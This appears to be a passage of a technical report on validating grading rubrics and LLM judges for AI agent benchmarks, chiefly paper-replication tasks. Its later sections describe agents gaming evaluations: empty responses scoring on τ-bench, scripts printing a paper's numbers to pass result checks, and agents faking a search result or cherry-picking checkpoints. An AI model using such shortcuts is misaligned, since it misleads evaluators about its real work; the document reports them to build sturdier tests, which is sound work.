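Two benchmarks from 2026 measure judge error one criterion at a time. RuVerBench, introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), is the closer of the two to replication because it uses agents' work. Each of its 2,458 cases has an agent's output and one criterion. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases and a record of a coding agent's work in the other 843. The coding records average 49,400 tokens, about seven times the length of the reports.

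Two groups of people separately labelled every case. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The team then tested 18 models as judges and scored them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the output meets and its accuracy on criteria that the output doesn't meet. Random guessing scores 50%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge of the research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of the coding records, with 89.4%. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people working alone. Most models did considerably worse on the coding records than on the reports.

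These figures may overstate how well judges would do on a new replication rubric. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed one kind of rubric error before the test began. Many of the coding criteria also concern whether the agent followed instructions and project rules, which is probably easier to judge than whether code correctly implements a method from a research paper.

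The other benchmark, *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026), tests whether judges can tell if a chatbot's response followed one particular instruction. Models produced most of the labels for its 3,486 cases. Four judges first marked whole checklists, and the team dropped every criterion all four agreed on. The judges then marked each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the case went into an "easy" set of 2,034. If they still disagreed, two further models read their reasons, and the case went into a "hard" set of 1,452 if those two agreed. People who checked a sample of 160 labels agreed with 85% of them.

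On the hard set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of only 56%, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 did best with 85%, but it had an advantage because it was one of the two models that settled the labels. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83%. The hard set consists entirely of cases that had divided other judges, so these low scores aren't typical of grading.

On both benchmarks, judges did better when they marked one criterion at a time. In RubricEval, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% when it marked criteria separately and 70% when it marked the whole checklist at once. On RuVerBench's coding records, every model that Peng and colleagues tested did worse with four or five criteria per request, often by more than ten points.

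The remaining judge errors may matter more for an agent's score than for its rank. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, had two judges grade the same 303 attempts. The stronger judge was stricter, but the gap between two of the agents hardly changed, going from 11.3 to 11.6 points.

### Using disagreement to find vague criteria

Judge error and rubric error are harder to separate when a criterion is vague. If a leaf requires "a sensible training setup", a human grader may pass a submission that a competent judge fails. JudgeEval would count this as the judge's mistake, although the wording is at fault. Some of the gap between o3-mini's 0.83 and a perfect 1 may therefore come from the rubrics. Knowing how often two people agreed on the same leaf would help to show how much, but Starace and colleagues do not report this.

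Disagreement between judges therefore suggests that a leaf may be vague, but judges also disagree about clear criteria. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three of the strongest models on RuVerBench. The mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records, even though the team had already removed the ambiguous criteria. Some mistakes came from accepting partial evidence, and others from adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. Pan and colleagues found that judges were also poor at checking a response's format, although format criteria are often clearly worded.

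A developer could separate the causes as follows:

1. Choose judges from at least three model families and several submissions of varying quality.
2. Have each judge mark every leaf separately, three times, and give its reasons.
3. If a judge contradicts itself on a leaf, take its majority verdict. If several judges do so, treat the leaf as disputed, because vague wording could be the reason.
4. Have someone who knows the paper read each disputed leaf and write down what should pass, before looking at the judges' reasons.
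5. Compare the reasons with the wording. If the wording supports more than one of the judges' interpretations, the rubric is at fault. If it supports only one, the other judges made a mistake.
6. Rewrite the vague leaves and have the same judges grade the submissions again. If they now agree, the wording was probably the problem.

Running one model many times can't replace the first step. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of research papers written by AI agents, had two judges grade 30 submissions. When regrading a submission, each judge gave the same mark at least 93% of the time, but on one part of the rubric one judge passed 12 submissions and the other passed 6. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that running the same model through several providers gives almost none of the independence of using different models.

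The reasons in the second step support the later comparison and can also help reduce disagreement between judges. When Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same responses using whole checklists, without giving reasons, the highest and lowest scores were 25 points apart. The gap fell to 12 points when the judges marked each criterion separately and explained their marks. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the grading method, and a developer who skipped this step would waste time rereading sound criteria.

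The leaf "the ablation shows that the component matters" is an example of the fifth step. In one submission, removing the component lowers accuracy in three setups and raises it slightly in a fourth. One judge passes the leaf because accuracy falls on average, and another fails it because of the fourth setup. Both interpretations fit the wording, so the writer has to decide from the paper which one to require. But if a judge fails the leaf about 32 bins because it never opened the relevant file, the wording needs no change.

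This procedure could save a lot of reading. Suppose that about 25 of the 416 leaves in an average PaperBench rubric (6%) are vague, and that the judges disagree on all of them. If each of three judges also makes independent mistakes on 10% of the clear leaves, they will disagree on 27% of those, or about 106. A person checking one submission would then read about 130 leaves instead of 416, and about one in five would be vague. With several submissions, the person could start with the leaves the judges disagree on most often, because vague wording should cause disagreement on more than one submission.

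If the judges all agree, their verdict is probably right. Pan and colleagues had people label 506 of the cases on which model judges had disagreed. When the four judges they chose all agreed, their verdict matched the human label 96.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a majority vote on disputed cases.

But models can also share an interpretation that people would reject. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests agents on reusing neuroscience data, two model judges rated the agents' decisions using a human-written solution as a reference. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.73 with each other but only about 0.50 with a human evaluator's, while two human evaluators' ratings correlated at 0.61. Having a person grade a sample of the undisputed leaves would catch some of these cases.

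Even a panel that includes people will agree on how to grade a leaf that has no basis in the paper, if its wording is clear. If the rubric omits an ablation, the panel has no grades to disagree about. Someone has to compare the rubric with the paper to find these errors.

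## Reviewing criteria and comparing two rubrics for the same task

The most direct way to find a rubric error is to read the criteria next to the paper. If someone else has written a rubric for the same paper, a reviewer can also compare the two. A criterion that appears in only one of them may be a mistake in that rubric or an omission from the other.

### Checking one criterion at a time

A reviewer can answer three questions about each leaf:

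1. Which passage in the paper or the addendum supports it? If there is none, the criterion is unfounded, or it depends on something nobody told the agent.
2. Which submitted file would settle it? The reviewer names the file and what the judge should find there. If two careful people could read that file and disagree, the wording needs work.
3. What else should pass? The reviewer writes down a legitimate alternative, such as a lookup table for the 32 bins, and checks that the wording would accept it.

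*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write software documentation, applies a rule like the first question to rubrics written by a language model. A second model, from a different family, audits each rubric. When the two models disagree about a criterion, it stays only if there is specific evidence for it, such as a place in the source code or a test. Any proposed change must also come with an explanation of how it would affect readers. A replication team could similarly ask what a grader would fail to notice without a given leaf.

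The second question is mostly about wording. *Rubricon* gives its models four rules: a criterion should be clear, self-contained, limited to one requirement and free of references to other criteria. "Uses the same settings as the previous experiment" breaks two of these rules, and a judge that sees only part of the rubric may be unable to identify the experiment.

These questions only help a reviewer find faults in existing criteria. To find missing ones, the reviewer has to list every experiment, table and figure in the paper that falls within the rubric's scope and write the matching leaves next to each. An ablation with no leaf beside it is then easy to see. Rubricon automates a version of this step by having a model split a task into small requirements and mark each as covered, partly covered or uncovered.

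A reviewer short of time should start with the leaves that hold the largest shares of the score, because mistakes there distort it most.

### Eight failure modes

Reviewers find more problems when they know what to look for. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight ways in which rubrics fail. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some by models. The experts wrote free-form critiques, GPT-5.2 drafted a first list from those critiques, and the experts revised it over four rounds until they found nothing new to add.

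The examples in the table are invented for a replication rubric.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A term of judgement has no objective anchor | "The hyperparameters are well chosen" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements, which rules out partial credit | "The code trains all four baselines and tests them on both datasets" |
| Ungrounded | The judge has to check a fact but has no adequate source for it | "The learning rate is the one the authors used", when the paper doesn't give it |
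| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion tests the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | A leaf requires 10,000 simulation runs, although a formula gives the exact answer |
| Missing criteria | Nothing covers an expected requirement | The main ablation has no leaf |
| Hackable | A submission can easily get a top score without being materially better | Most of the weight is on plots and tables existing, whatever they contain |
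| Low signal | Submissions of very different quality get similar scores | Most leaves concern downloading data and installing libraries |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward or penalize the same thing | "Implements the loss function" and "The training objective follows equation 3", which is the loss function |

When Qi and colleagues had three people label rubrics independently, pairs of them agreed 87% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 80%, on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid. That judgement is probably also the hardest in replication, because the reviewer has to know which departures from the paper would change the result.

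None of the five collections concerned replication, and Qi and colleagues don't claim their list is complete. For some of the labels, reviewers also need to decide whether to make a repair, rather than making it automatically. Liu and colleagues, for example, tried to merge overlapping criteria in their documentation rubrics but kept the overlap because the merged versions sometimes lost important distinctions.

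The list also suggests that reviewers should look for different problems in human and generated rubrics. Qi and colleagues found that 63% of the human-written rubrics were misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of the generated ones. The generated rubrics were more often subjective (87% against 53%) and non-atomic (60% against 26%). Both kinds often had missing criteria (47% of the human rubrics and 37% of the generated ones). These percentages could come from as few as 19 human and 30 generated rubrics, and the two groups were written for different tasks, so the differences are only a rough guide.

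#### How much of the review a model can do

Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the list and asked it to label 50 more rubrics. Its labels matched the experts' fairly well for subjective rubrics (an F1 of 0.86) and for misaligned or rigid ones (0.75), but it didn't correctly identify any hackable rubrics (0). A reader can spot a subjective term from the wording alone, but finding a hackable rubric requires thinking about how an agent might exploit it.

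*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, which builds on the RIFT list, planted one defect at a time in expert-written rubrics to test how well it could be detected. A strong language model named the defect correctly 57% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A method that combined 17 separate measurements of each rubric was right 75% of the time.

When the researchers moved weight away from the important criteria but left every criterion's text unchanged, 16 of the 17 measurements didn't change. A person who reads only the criteria would also miss this error, so someone has to review the weights separately. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the weights tended to be higher for criteria that a panel rated as less essential. The panel consisted of language models, so some of these cases may be the panel's mistakes.

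In the same study, merging several criteria into one made the rubrics worse but raised their average relevance score, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. A developer who had reviewers rate each leaf for relevance and then kept the rubric with the highest average would therefore favour merged criteria.

### Expert approval is not enough

Reviews of published benchmarks show that it is risky to treat a rubric as correct just because a qualified person has approved it. OpenAI, for example, has questioned the validity of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, because its narrow tests can reject correct alternative solutions, as Liu and colleagues note. A rigid leaf in a replication rubric can also reject correct alternatives.

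*FinAutoRubric* estimates, from a small sample, how often expert rubrics contain factual errors. Three financial analysts reviewed rubrics for 45 questions from three published benchmarks, and the expert rubrics for three of those questions contained an error. *FinAutoRubric* reports that one of them had the revenue of two Intel divisions falling in 2024, when both had grown. The researchers knew about two of the errors before the review and learned of the third during it.

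The two analysts who used an AI assistant with web access to check figures noticed all three errors. The third analyst, who did not use the assistant, mentioned none of them and preferred one of the faulty rubrics because of its weighting. Three people are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits the advice to look up the source of each criterion, since a reviewer who only asks whether a rubric seems reasonable can approve a wrong number.

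Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied the RIFT list to HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria that physicians wrote and vetted. They had five model judges look for faults and counted those that most judges flagged. By this measure, 56% of the criteria were misaligned or rigid, 21% were ungrounded, 16% were subjective and 11% were non-atomic. The judges also marked 89% of the conversations as lacking a criterion that the user's request called for.

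No physician checked these figures and the judges mostly flagged different criteria, so they are not counts of confirmed errors. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged between 0.08 and 0.30 for the various faults. The same models agreed closely when they used the criteria to grade answers, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.88. So models can agree on whether a response meets a criterion while disagreeing about whether the criterion is any good. A developer could use their flags to decide which leaves a person should read first, but shouldn't delete leaves because of them.

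#### What bundled criteria do to scores

Dixit and Hosseini measured how non-atomic criteria affect scores. They split each one into equal parts, changed nothing else, and had the same judge grade the same responses again.

Splitting a bundled leaf can raise or lower a submission's score, depending on the leaf's wording. Suppose a leaf worth 10% of the score covers two datasets and is split into two 5% leaves, one for each dataset. A submission with results on only one dataset gets 5% after the split. Before the split, it would have received nothing if the leaf required results on both datasets, and 10% if the leaf required results on at least one.

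On HealthBench Professional, splitting bundled criteria of the "at least one" kind lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in conversations that had them, and splitting the "all of" kind raised scores by 19. Across the whole benchmark, splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points without changing their ranking. A shift of that size could still change whether an agent clears a pass threshold.

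Splitting a leaf isn't always an improvement. Dixit and Hosseini point out that the writer may have meant "at least one of". In replication this will often be true, because the phrase is a natural way to allow alternatives. If a leaf accepts either a simulation or a formula, splitting it would take half the leaf's marks from every submission that sensibly chose one. Leaves that require "all of" several things are better candidates for splitting, unless the parts are worthless separately.

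### Measuring the overlap between two rubrics

When a reference rubric exists, a reviewer can match its criteria with those of a new rubric and count how many correspond. Two figures summarize the result:

- Precision is the share of the new rubric's criteria that match something in the reference.
- Recall is the share of the reference's criteria that something in the new rubric matches.

F1 combines them with the same formula as in JudgeEval, but here nobody has to grade a submission.

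In this invented example, an expert has written five criteria and a model has written eight.

| Expert's criteria | Model's criteria |
|---|---|
| Trains with the paper's loss and learning rate | Uses the paper's loss; uses the paper's learning rate |
| Evaluates on the named test set | Evaluates on the named test set |
| New method beats the baseline | New method scores above the baseline |
| Tunes the baseline as the paper describes | – |
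| Removing the component lowers accuracy | – |
| – | Rescales the data; fixes the random seed; saves the trained model; includes a README file |

Four of the model's eight criteria match the expert's, so precision is 4/8, or 0.50. Those four cover three of the expert's five criteria, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The match counts differ because the model split one of the expert's criteria in two.

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ (0.50 + 0.60) ≈ 0.55

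Evaluators should report precision and recall as well as F1, because the rubric needs a different fix depending on which is low. Low recall suggests the model left criteria out, and low precision suggests it added extra ones. A model can also raise its recall by writing more criteria, which only precision would reveal.

None of these figures reflects the criteria's weights. Recall would be 0.60 whether the missing ablation were worth 2% or 40% of the expert's score. A reviewer can correct for this by adding up the weights of the covered criteria instead of counting them.

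### What counts as a match

Precision and recall depend on someone's judgment about which criteria are similar enough to count as a match, so they are less exact than they look. One reviewer might match "uses a suitable learning rate" with "uses a learning rate of 0.001" because both concern the learning rate. Another might not, because only the second criterion would fail a submission that used 0.1.

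*RubricRAG* has a model rate, from 0 to 9, how similar each generated criterion is to each reference criterion, rather than decide whether they match. The ratings are then rescaled to between 0 and 1. Precision is the average of each generated criterion's highest similarity to any reference criterion, and recall is the average of each reference criterion's highest similarity to any generated criterion. The drawback is that vague resemblance earns credit. If every criterion's highest similarity were 0.5, F1 would be 0.5 even if no two criteria required the same thing.

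The instructions for matching criteria can change the F1 score severalfold. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 105 health questions. F1 was around 0.5 with one set of matching instructions and as low as 0.1 with a stricter set. F1 scores from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same matching instructions.

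*FinAutoRubric* shows where much of the difference between two rubrics can come from. It measured recall against expert rubrics on three finance benchmarks, using two matching rules. Under the looser rule, a generated criterion matched an expert's if it asked for the same thing, such as a company's revenue growth. Under the stricter rule, it also had to state the same expected value. The table compares FinAutoRubric's rubrics with those of five other generators.

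| Benchmark | Five other generators, same demand | Five other generators, same demand and value | FinAutoRubric, same demand | FinAutoRubric, same demand and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 65–92% | 21–33% | 78% | 61% |
| FrontierFinance | 47–68% | 13–33% | 45% | 41% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 88–95% | 17–46% | 94% | 81% |

By the looser rule, the other generators covered between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria, and some did better than FinAutoRubric. By the stricter rule, none covered more than 46%, because their criteria addressed the right points but mostly didn't state the right answers. FinAutoRubric has a built-in advantage on the stricter rule because its agents research every expected value before writing the criterion, while most of the other generators looked nothing up.

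The stricter rule is more informative because the value a criterion requires often decides whether a response passes. Under the looser rule, a long list of topics will overlap with almost any expert's list. A generator called Qworld covered 68% to 94% of the experts' criteria by that rule, yet on all three benchmarks its rubrics agreed least with the experts' on how to rank responses.

A replication study should also use both rules. The criteria "removing the component changes accuracy" and "removing the component lowers accuracy" cover the same requirement, but only the second would fail a submission with the opposite result. For result-match leaves, the expected value would usually be a direction or a range. A model should find these values more easily than it does in finance, because most of them are in the paper it is given.

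Rubrics can also contradict each other. If one requires 32 bins and the other 64, a loose matching rule counts the two criteria as a match and a strict rule counts them as unrelated. Neither result shows that one of them may be wrong, so reviewers should record conflicts separately and check them against the paper first.

Matching is also harder when the rubrics are long, since two average PaperBench rubrics would have about 173,000 possible pairs of leaves. Matching the upper branches first and then comparing only the leaves beneath matched branches would take less work. It would also help when one writer has covered an experiment in two leaves and the other in twenty.

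### Two rubrics written separately

Most comparisons measure how much of an expert's rubric a model can reproduce and treat everything else the model wrote as surplus. DoGBench has the clearest design for examining both the experts' and the models' criteria. Software maintainers and a set of language models each wrote rubrics for the same 23 documentation tasks, and neither group saw the other's.

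The maintainers commented on several attempts at each task without knowing who had written which. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the comments into draft criteria, and the maintainers then edited, added or deleted criteria and approved each one. This took about 30 minutes to an hour per task. For the other set of rubrics, GPT-5.6 Sol researched the software and what its readers needed to know. The models drafted criteria from that research, compared attempts to find differences the draft didn't cover, and revised the rubric after the second model audited it.

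| | Maintainers' criteria, checked against the generated rubrics | Generated criteria, checked against the maintainers' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 220 (90.9%) | 216 (59.8%) |
| Absent | 17 (7.0%) | 137 (38.0%) |
| In conflict | 5 (2.1%) | 8 (2.2%) |
| Total | 242 | 361 |

Recall was 0.91 and precision 0.60, for an F1 of about 0.72. The usual interpretation of that precision would be that two-fifths of the criteria the models wrote were wrong or unnecessary. RubricRAG, for example, labels generated criteria that match nothing in the reference as "hallucinations".

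Liu and colleagues examined the 137 absent criteria and found that 76 were routine or defensive checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as following the project's formatting conventions or not inventing commands. Excluding them would raise precision to 76%. When experts later read the generated rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of themselves. Liu and colleagues describe this follow-up as qualitative and limited in scale, so it doesn't show how many of the other 61 criteria were worth including.

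There are also reasons to be cautious about the 91%. Partial matches counted as covered, so a generated criterion could omit part of what the maintainer wanted and still count. A language model had drafted the maintainers' criteria from their comments, which may have made the two sets more alike in wording and level of detail. Only one maintainer reviewed each task, and some maintainers cared more about style while others cared more about how the documentation was organized. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents.

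### When the reference is the one at fault

A criterion in the model's rubric may therefore be unmatched because the reference omitted it. In the invented example, suppose the paper's appendix explains that the data must be rescaled before training. The model included a criterion for this step, but the expert forgot to, so the calculation counted it against the model. Adding the criterion to the reference raises precision from 0.50 to 0.63 and recall from 0.60 to 0.67, although the model's rubric hasn't changed.

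Conversely, a model can lose recall for leaving out something that should never have been in the reference. In the FinAutoRubric study, three analysts compared expert and generated rubrics without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgements and the expert's in 21, with 7 ties. On FrontierFinance they preferred the generated rubric in 42 of 45, even though FinAutoRubric covered only 41% of the experts' criteria there by the stricter rule. They complained, among other things, that the expert rubrics gave marks for facts the question didn't require.

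These analysts worked for the company behind FinAutoRubric, so an outside panel might have been less favourable. They also wanted different things from a rubric. One objected to giving every step equal marks regardless of importance, while another wanted credit for each step so that a single slip wouldn't lose all the marks. Part of the disagreement between two rubrics may come from preferences like these, which checking against the source wouldn't settle.

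The two studies cover finance and software documentation, and their rubrics are far shorter than PaperBench's. In DoGBench, maintainers wrote an average of about 11 criteria and models wrote 16. The studies' percentages can't be applied to replication, where Hong and colleagues found only modest similarity between generated and reference criteria. But a reference rubric for a paper can be incomplete in the same way, and a replication team can check this more easily because it can look up most disputed criteria in the paper.

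To do this, a reviewer would collect the unmatched and conflicting criteria from both rubrics, remove any sign of which rubric each came from, and sort them by what the paper supports:

- If the paper supports a criterion and it matters to the result, it belongs in both rubrics.
- If the paper supports it but it hardly matters, either rubric can leave it out, and it shouldn't count as an error on either side.
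- If nothing in the paper or addendum supports it, the rubric that contains it has an unfounded leaf.
- If the paper is unclear, the question goes to the author.

The REPRO-Bench corrections came from going back to the sources in a similar way. It is better to do this before calculating precision and recall, so that both are measured against a reference that someone has checked.

Even a corrected reference can be missing something that neither writer thought of. If the expert and the model both forget the ablation, all their criteria may still match, giving an F1 of 1. Checking the reference against the list of experiments drawn up from the paper would reveal the gap, unless the list omits the ablation too.

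## Testing a rubric on submissions of known quality

Grading submissions of known quality can reveal errors that reviewers and rubric writers missed, and it doesn't require a second rubric. A sound rubric gives good replications high scores and bad ones low scores, and ranks the rest roughly as experts would.

A developer could prepare five test submissions for each paper.

| Test submission | Score to expect | Rubric error behind a different score |
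|---|---|---|
| Empty repository | 0% | Leaves that pass when there is nothing to grade |
| Script that prints the paper's numbers | Close to 0% | Lenient result leaves |
| Good replication with one planted fault | Lower by what the broken part is worth | A missing leaf, a bad weight or two leaves for the same thing |
| Good replication that uses another valid method | Close to 100% | Rigid or unfounded leaves |
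| The authors' own code | High, apart from its gaps and bugs | Leaves that contradict how the authors got their results |

An unexpected score can also come from a judge error, so a person should first check the marks on the leaves that produced it.

### Submissions that should score nothing

Agents that do nothing have passed tasks on well-known benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and applied it to ten popular AI agent benchmarks. They found flawed tasks in seven and flawed ways of judging success in seven.

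One of the ten was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the booking records stay the same, so an agent that returns only empty responses scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has some tasks with no valid answer, and its model judge accepted an empty reply to them.

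None of the ten is a replication benchmark. On PaperBench, an empty repository could get marks only for code, because it has no reproduce.sh script. It might get them if a rubric leaf is worded negatively. For example, an empty repository satisfies "the code does not train on the test set" but not "the code trains only on the training set". If an empty repository scores 5%, many other submissions probably also get those five points without earning them.

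A slightly fuller version of this test uses a repository of sensibly named but empty functions, with a README that describes the paper's method. Any leaf this repository passes gives credit for a description instead of an implementation.

A submission with hard-coded results contains the paper's numbers but not its experiments. PaperBench's rerun on a fresh machine should catch an agent that has typed the numbers into a results file. It may not catch a reproduce.sh that calls a second script to print the numbers, because the output appears during the rerun and the judge of a result-match leaf doesn't see the second script.

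In the example rubric from the first section, this submission could pass both result leaves and score 33.3% without implementing anything, even though each leaf is sound by itself. A benchmark could prevent this by crediting a result only if the submission also passes the leaves for the method and the run behind it.

Agents' shortcuts are often less obvious than this, and a developer can copy real ones into test submissions. Falck and colleagues describe several from attempts at Replica's tasks. In a task about a system that improves its own code by searching through many variants, the agent skipped the search and wrote the "discovered" variant by hand. In another attempt, the agent used a neural network's starting values and extra training objectives to steer it towards the right behaviour, then picked a saved version that happened to show the published result.

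### Planting one fault at a time

Software engineers check their tests by planting bugs in a working program and counting how many the tests catch, which they call mutation testing. A developer can check a rubric in a similar way:

1. Choose a replication that experts consider good, and grade it.
2. Ask someone who knows the paper but hasn't read the rubric to list faults that would matter, and to estimate how many points each should cost.
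3. Make one copy of the submission for each fault, and rerun the experiments that the fault affects.
4. Grade the copies and compare each drop in score with the estimate.

The person who lists the faults shouldn't see the rubric, because they might then think only of faults it already covers.

A complete submission scores 100% on the example rubric, and deleting the ablation should lower the score to 75%. If the writer forgot the ablation leaf, the score stays at 100%. If the leaf has a weight of 1 instead of 3, the score falls by only 16.7 points. If the writer included the ablation twice, at full weight each time, the score falls by 28.6 points.

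Sometimes the rubric is right to produce a large drop in score. A submission with a mistake in the loss function should lose marks for its results as well as its code, since everything trained with that function will be wrong. The person estimating how far each fault should lower the score has to include its effects on later results.

Some of the faulty test submissions should contain misleading signs of success. Zhu and colleagues found that CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites, detected one kind of attack by searching the database's log for the command SLEEP. The command can appear in the log without having run, and giving agents credit in these cases raised measured performance by 32.5%. A replication leaf that passes whenever a log mentions the ablation has the same weakness. A developer could expose it with a submission that prints "ablation" and then runs the full method.

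Rubric testers should also check that a planted fault really makes the submission worse. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* examines a method from *RubricRAG* that produces bad answers to health questions by asking a model to satisfy the rubric for a different question. Across eight models, the answers lost only 9% to 37% of the expert criteria they would otherwise have passed. The experts' rubrics scored physicians' own answers above supposedly bad ones only about 60% of the time. Either those rubrics were poor, or the answers weren't as good and bad as their labels implied. Planted faults are easier to check in replication, because anyone can confirm that an ablation is missing.

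Grading ten faulty copies three times each, to average out noise in the judge's scores, would cost about $2,000 per paper at the $66 per grading that Starace and colleagues reported in 2025. That is less than half of the roughly $5,000 that a PaperBench rubric may have cost to write. The computing for the reruns would be extra.

### Submissions that should pass

A submission that uses a different but valid method can show whether the rubric is too rigid. Someone other than the rubric's writer should build it, because the writer would probably have already allowed for any alternative they thought of. Suppose a submission replaces the paper's simulation with an exact formula and reproduces the published result, but fails a methods leaf. That leaf may require something the result doesn't depend on. A full second replication would take days, so a developer might build alternatives only for the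 parts of the paper that carry the most weight in the rubric.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include an "oracle solver", a program that completes each task correctly, to show that the task can be done. It helps to rerun this program from time to time because tasks can stop working. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had stopped working because websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. A replication task can also break if a dataset moves or a software package disappears.

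A developer who has no complete solution can look for odd patterns in trial runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a task may be impossible if it looks easy but agents keep failing it, and that a shortcut may exist if agents succeed only on the hard tasks. If every strong attempt fails both a leaf about loading the data and a leaf about a difficult result, the one about loading the data deserves more scrutiny.

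The authors' own code is the obvious choice for a good submission, but its gaps and bugs make its score easy to misread. A developer should add the missing reproduce.sh, run the code and sort the leaves it fails by cause:

- If the code for an experiment is missing, the failure isn't evidence against the leaf.
- If the code has a bug, the methods leaf may be right. The result leaf may still be wrong, because the published figure could depend on the bug.
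- If the code works but does something the leaf doesn't allow, the paper should settle the matter. A leaf that contradicts the paper is wrong, and a leaf that adds a requirement the paper doesn't mention is probably too rigid.

If the rubric's writer consulted the authors' code, a high score for that code is weak evidence that the rubric is sound, because the code will pass any leaf criteria that copy its arbitrary details.

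The authors' code is also a convenient place to plant faults. A developer could start with JudgeEval's modified versions of such code, if experts judged them again without the rubric.

### Finding defects by comparing attempts

Making test submissions by hand takes expert time. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead use AI agents' attempts, and don't need to know beforehand which attempt is best. They argue that some defects can't be found by reading a rubric, because whether a criterion is unfair depends on what competent attempts look like.

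In this method, agents make several attempts at a task, ideally with different models and settings. A model judge marks every attempt on every criterion and gives evidence for each mark. Another model then compares the attempts and looks for four defects. The replication examples in the table are invented.

| Defect | Sign of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Attempts that do what the task asks still fail the criterion | A leaf requires a rescaling formula, and attempts that sort rewards into the right bins with a lookup table fail it |
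| Incompleteness | Attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers | One attempt tunes the baseline and another doesn't, but they get the same score |
| Non-discrimination | Every attempt gets the same mark | Every repository includes a README file |
| Non-checkability | The judge can't support its mark with evidence, and the mark changes between gradings | "The training setup is sensible" |

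In the last step, a model repairs the rubric by rewording, adding or merging criteria. The process repeats until the rubric passes the checks or the budget runs out. If the judge regrades the same attempts each time, any consistent change in their scores comes from the edits to the rubric.

A criterion can be sound even if every attempt gets the same mark on it. Every attempt may fail the leaf for a paper's main result because the result is hard to reproduce, and removing that leaf would make the rubric lenient. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore treat identical marks as a reason to check the criterion against the task. They also want attempts of mixed quality, since uniformly strong or weak attempts would get nearly the same marks on every criterion.

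#### The spreadsheet case study

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on three models' solutions to 259 spreadsheet tasks. The benchmark supplies a correct workbook for each task, and they called a solution wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was meant to change matched that workbook.

RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong solutions, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 solutions that the benchmark's own checker accepted, while the other rubrics failed 2.6%.

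The checker was rigid. One task was to replace typed-in numbers with formulas where appropriate. A model replaced the number 0.053 with a formula that gives 0.053, and the checker counted the cell as an error. The same solution received full marks under RubricCraft's rubric, which allowed equivalent formulas.

The repairs contributed little to these results. Hasanbeig and colleagues graded one model's solutions three times with each of four kinds of rubric.

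| Rubric | Wrong solutions passed |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft, before repair | 32.7% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using one model's attempts | 32.1% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using three models' attempts | 40.6% |

The unrepaired rubrics were already much better than the simple ones. The model that wrote them had a more detailed prompt and could see how the correct workbook differed from the original. The nearest equivalent for replication would be to show the rubric writer the authors' code.

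Repairs based on three models' attempts appear to have made the rubrics more lenient, but this is partly because some of the "correct" workbooks were wrong. AI reviewers audited 19 rubrics that only the three-model version had changed. They judged that 11 of the repairs improved the rubric and 4 made it worse, and they found errors in the "correct" workbook for 11 of the 19 tasks. No humans checked these judgements, and Hasanbeig and colleagues developed the repairs on the same solutions they then graded.

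One of the bad repairs allowed a mistake that all three models had made. This is a serious limitation for replication, because if every agent skips a step such as rescaling the data, their attempts won't differ on that step and the method can't detect a problem there.

The study also found that marks can be unstable because the judge is missing information. The solution workbooks initially lacked the computed values of their formulas, and 16.5% of the judge's pass or fail verdicts changed between gradings. After the researchers recalculated the workbooks, 9.1% changed. A developer who finds an unstable replication leaf should therefore check that the judge has the right log and output files before rewriting the leaf.

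### Do experts rank submissions the same way?

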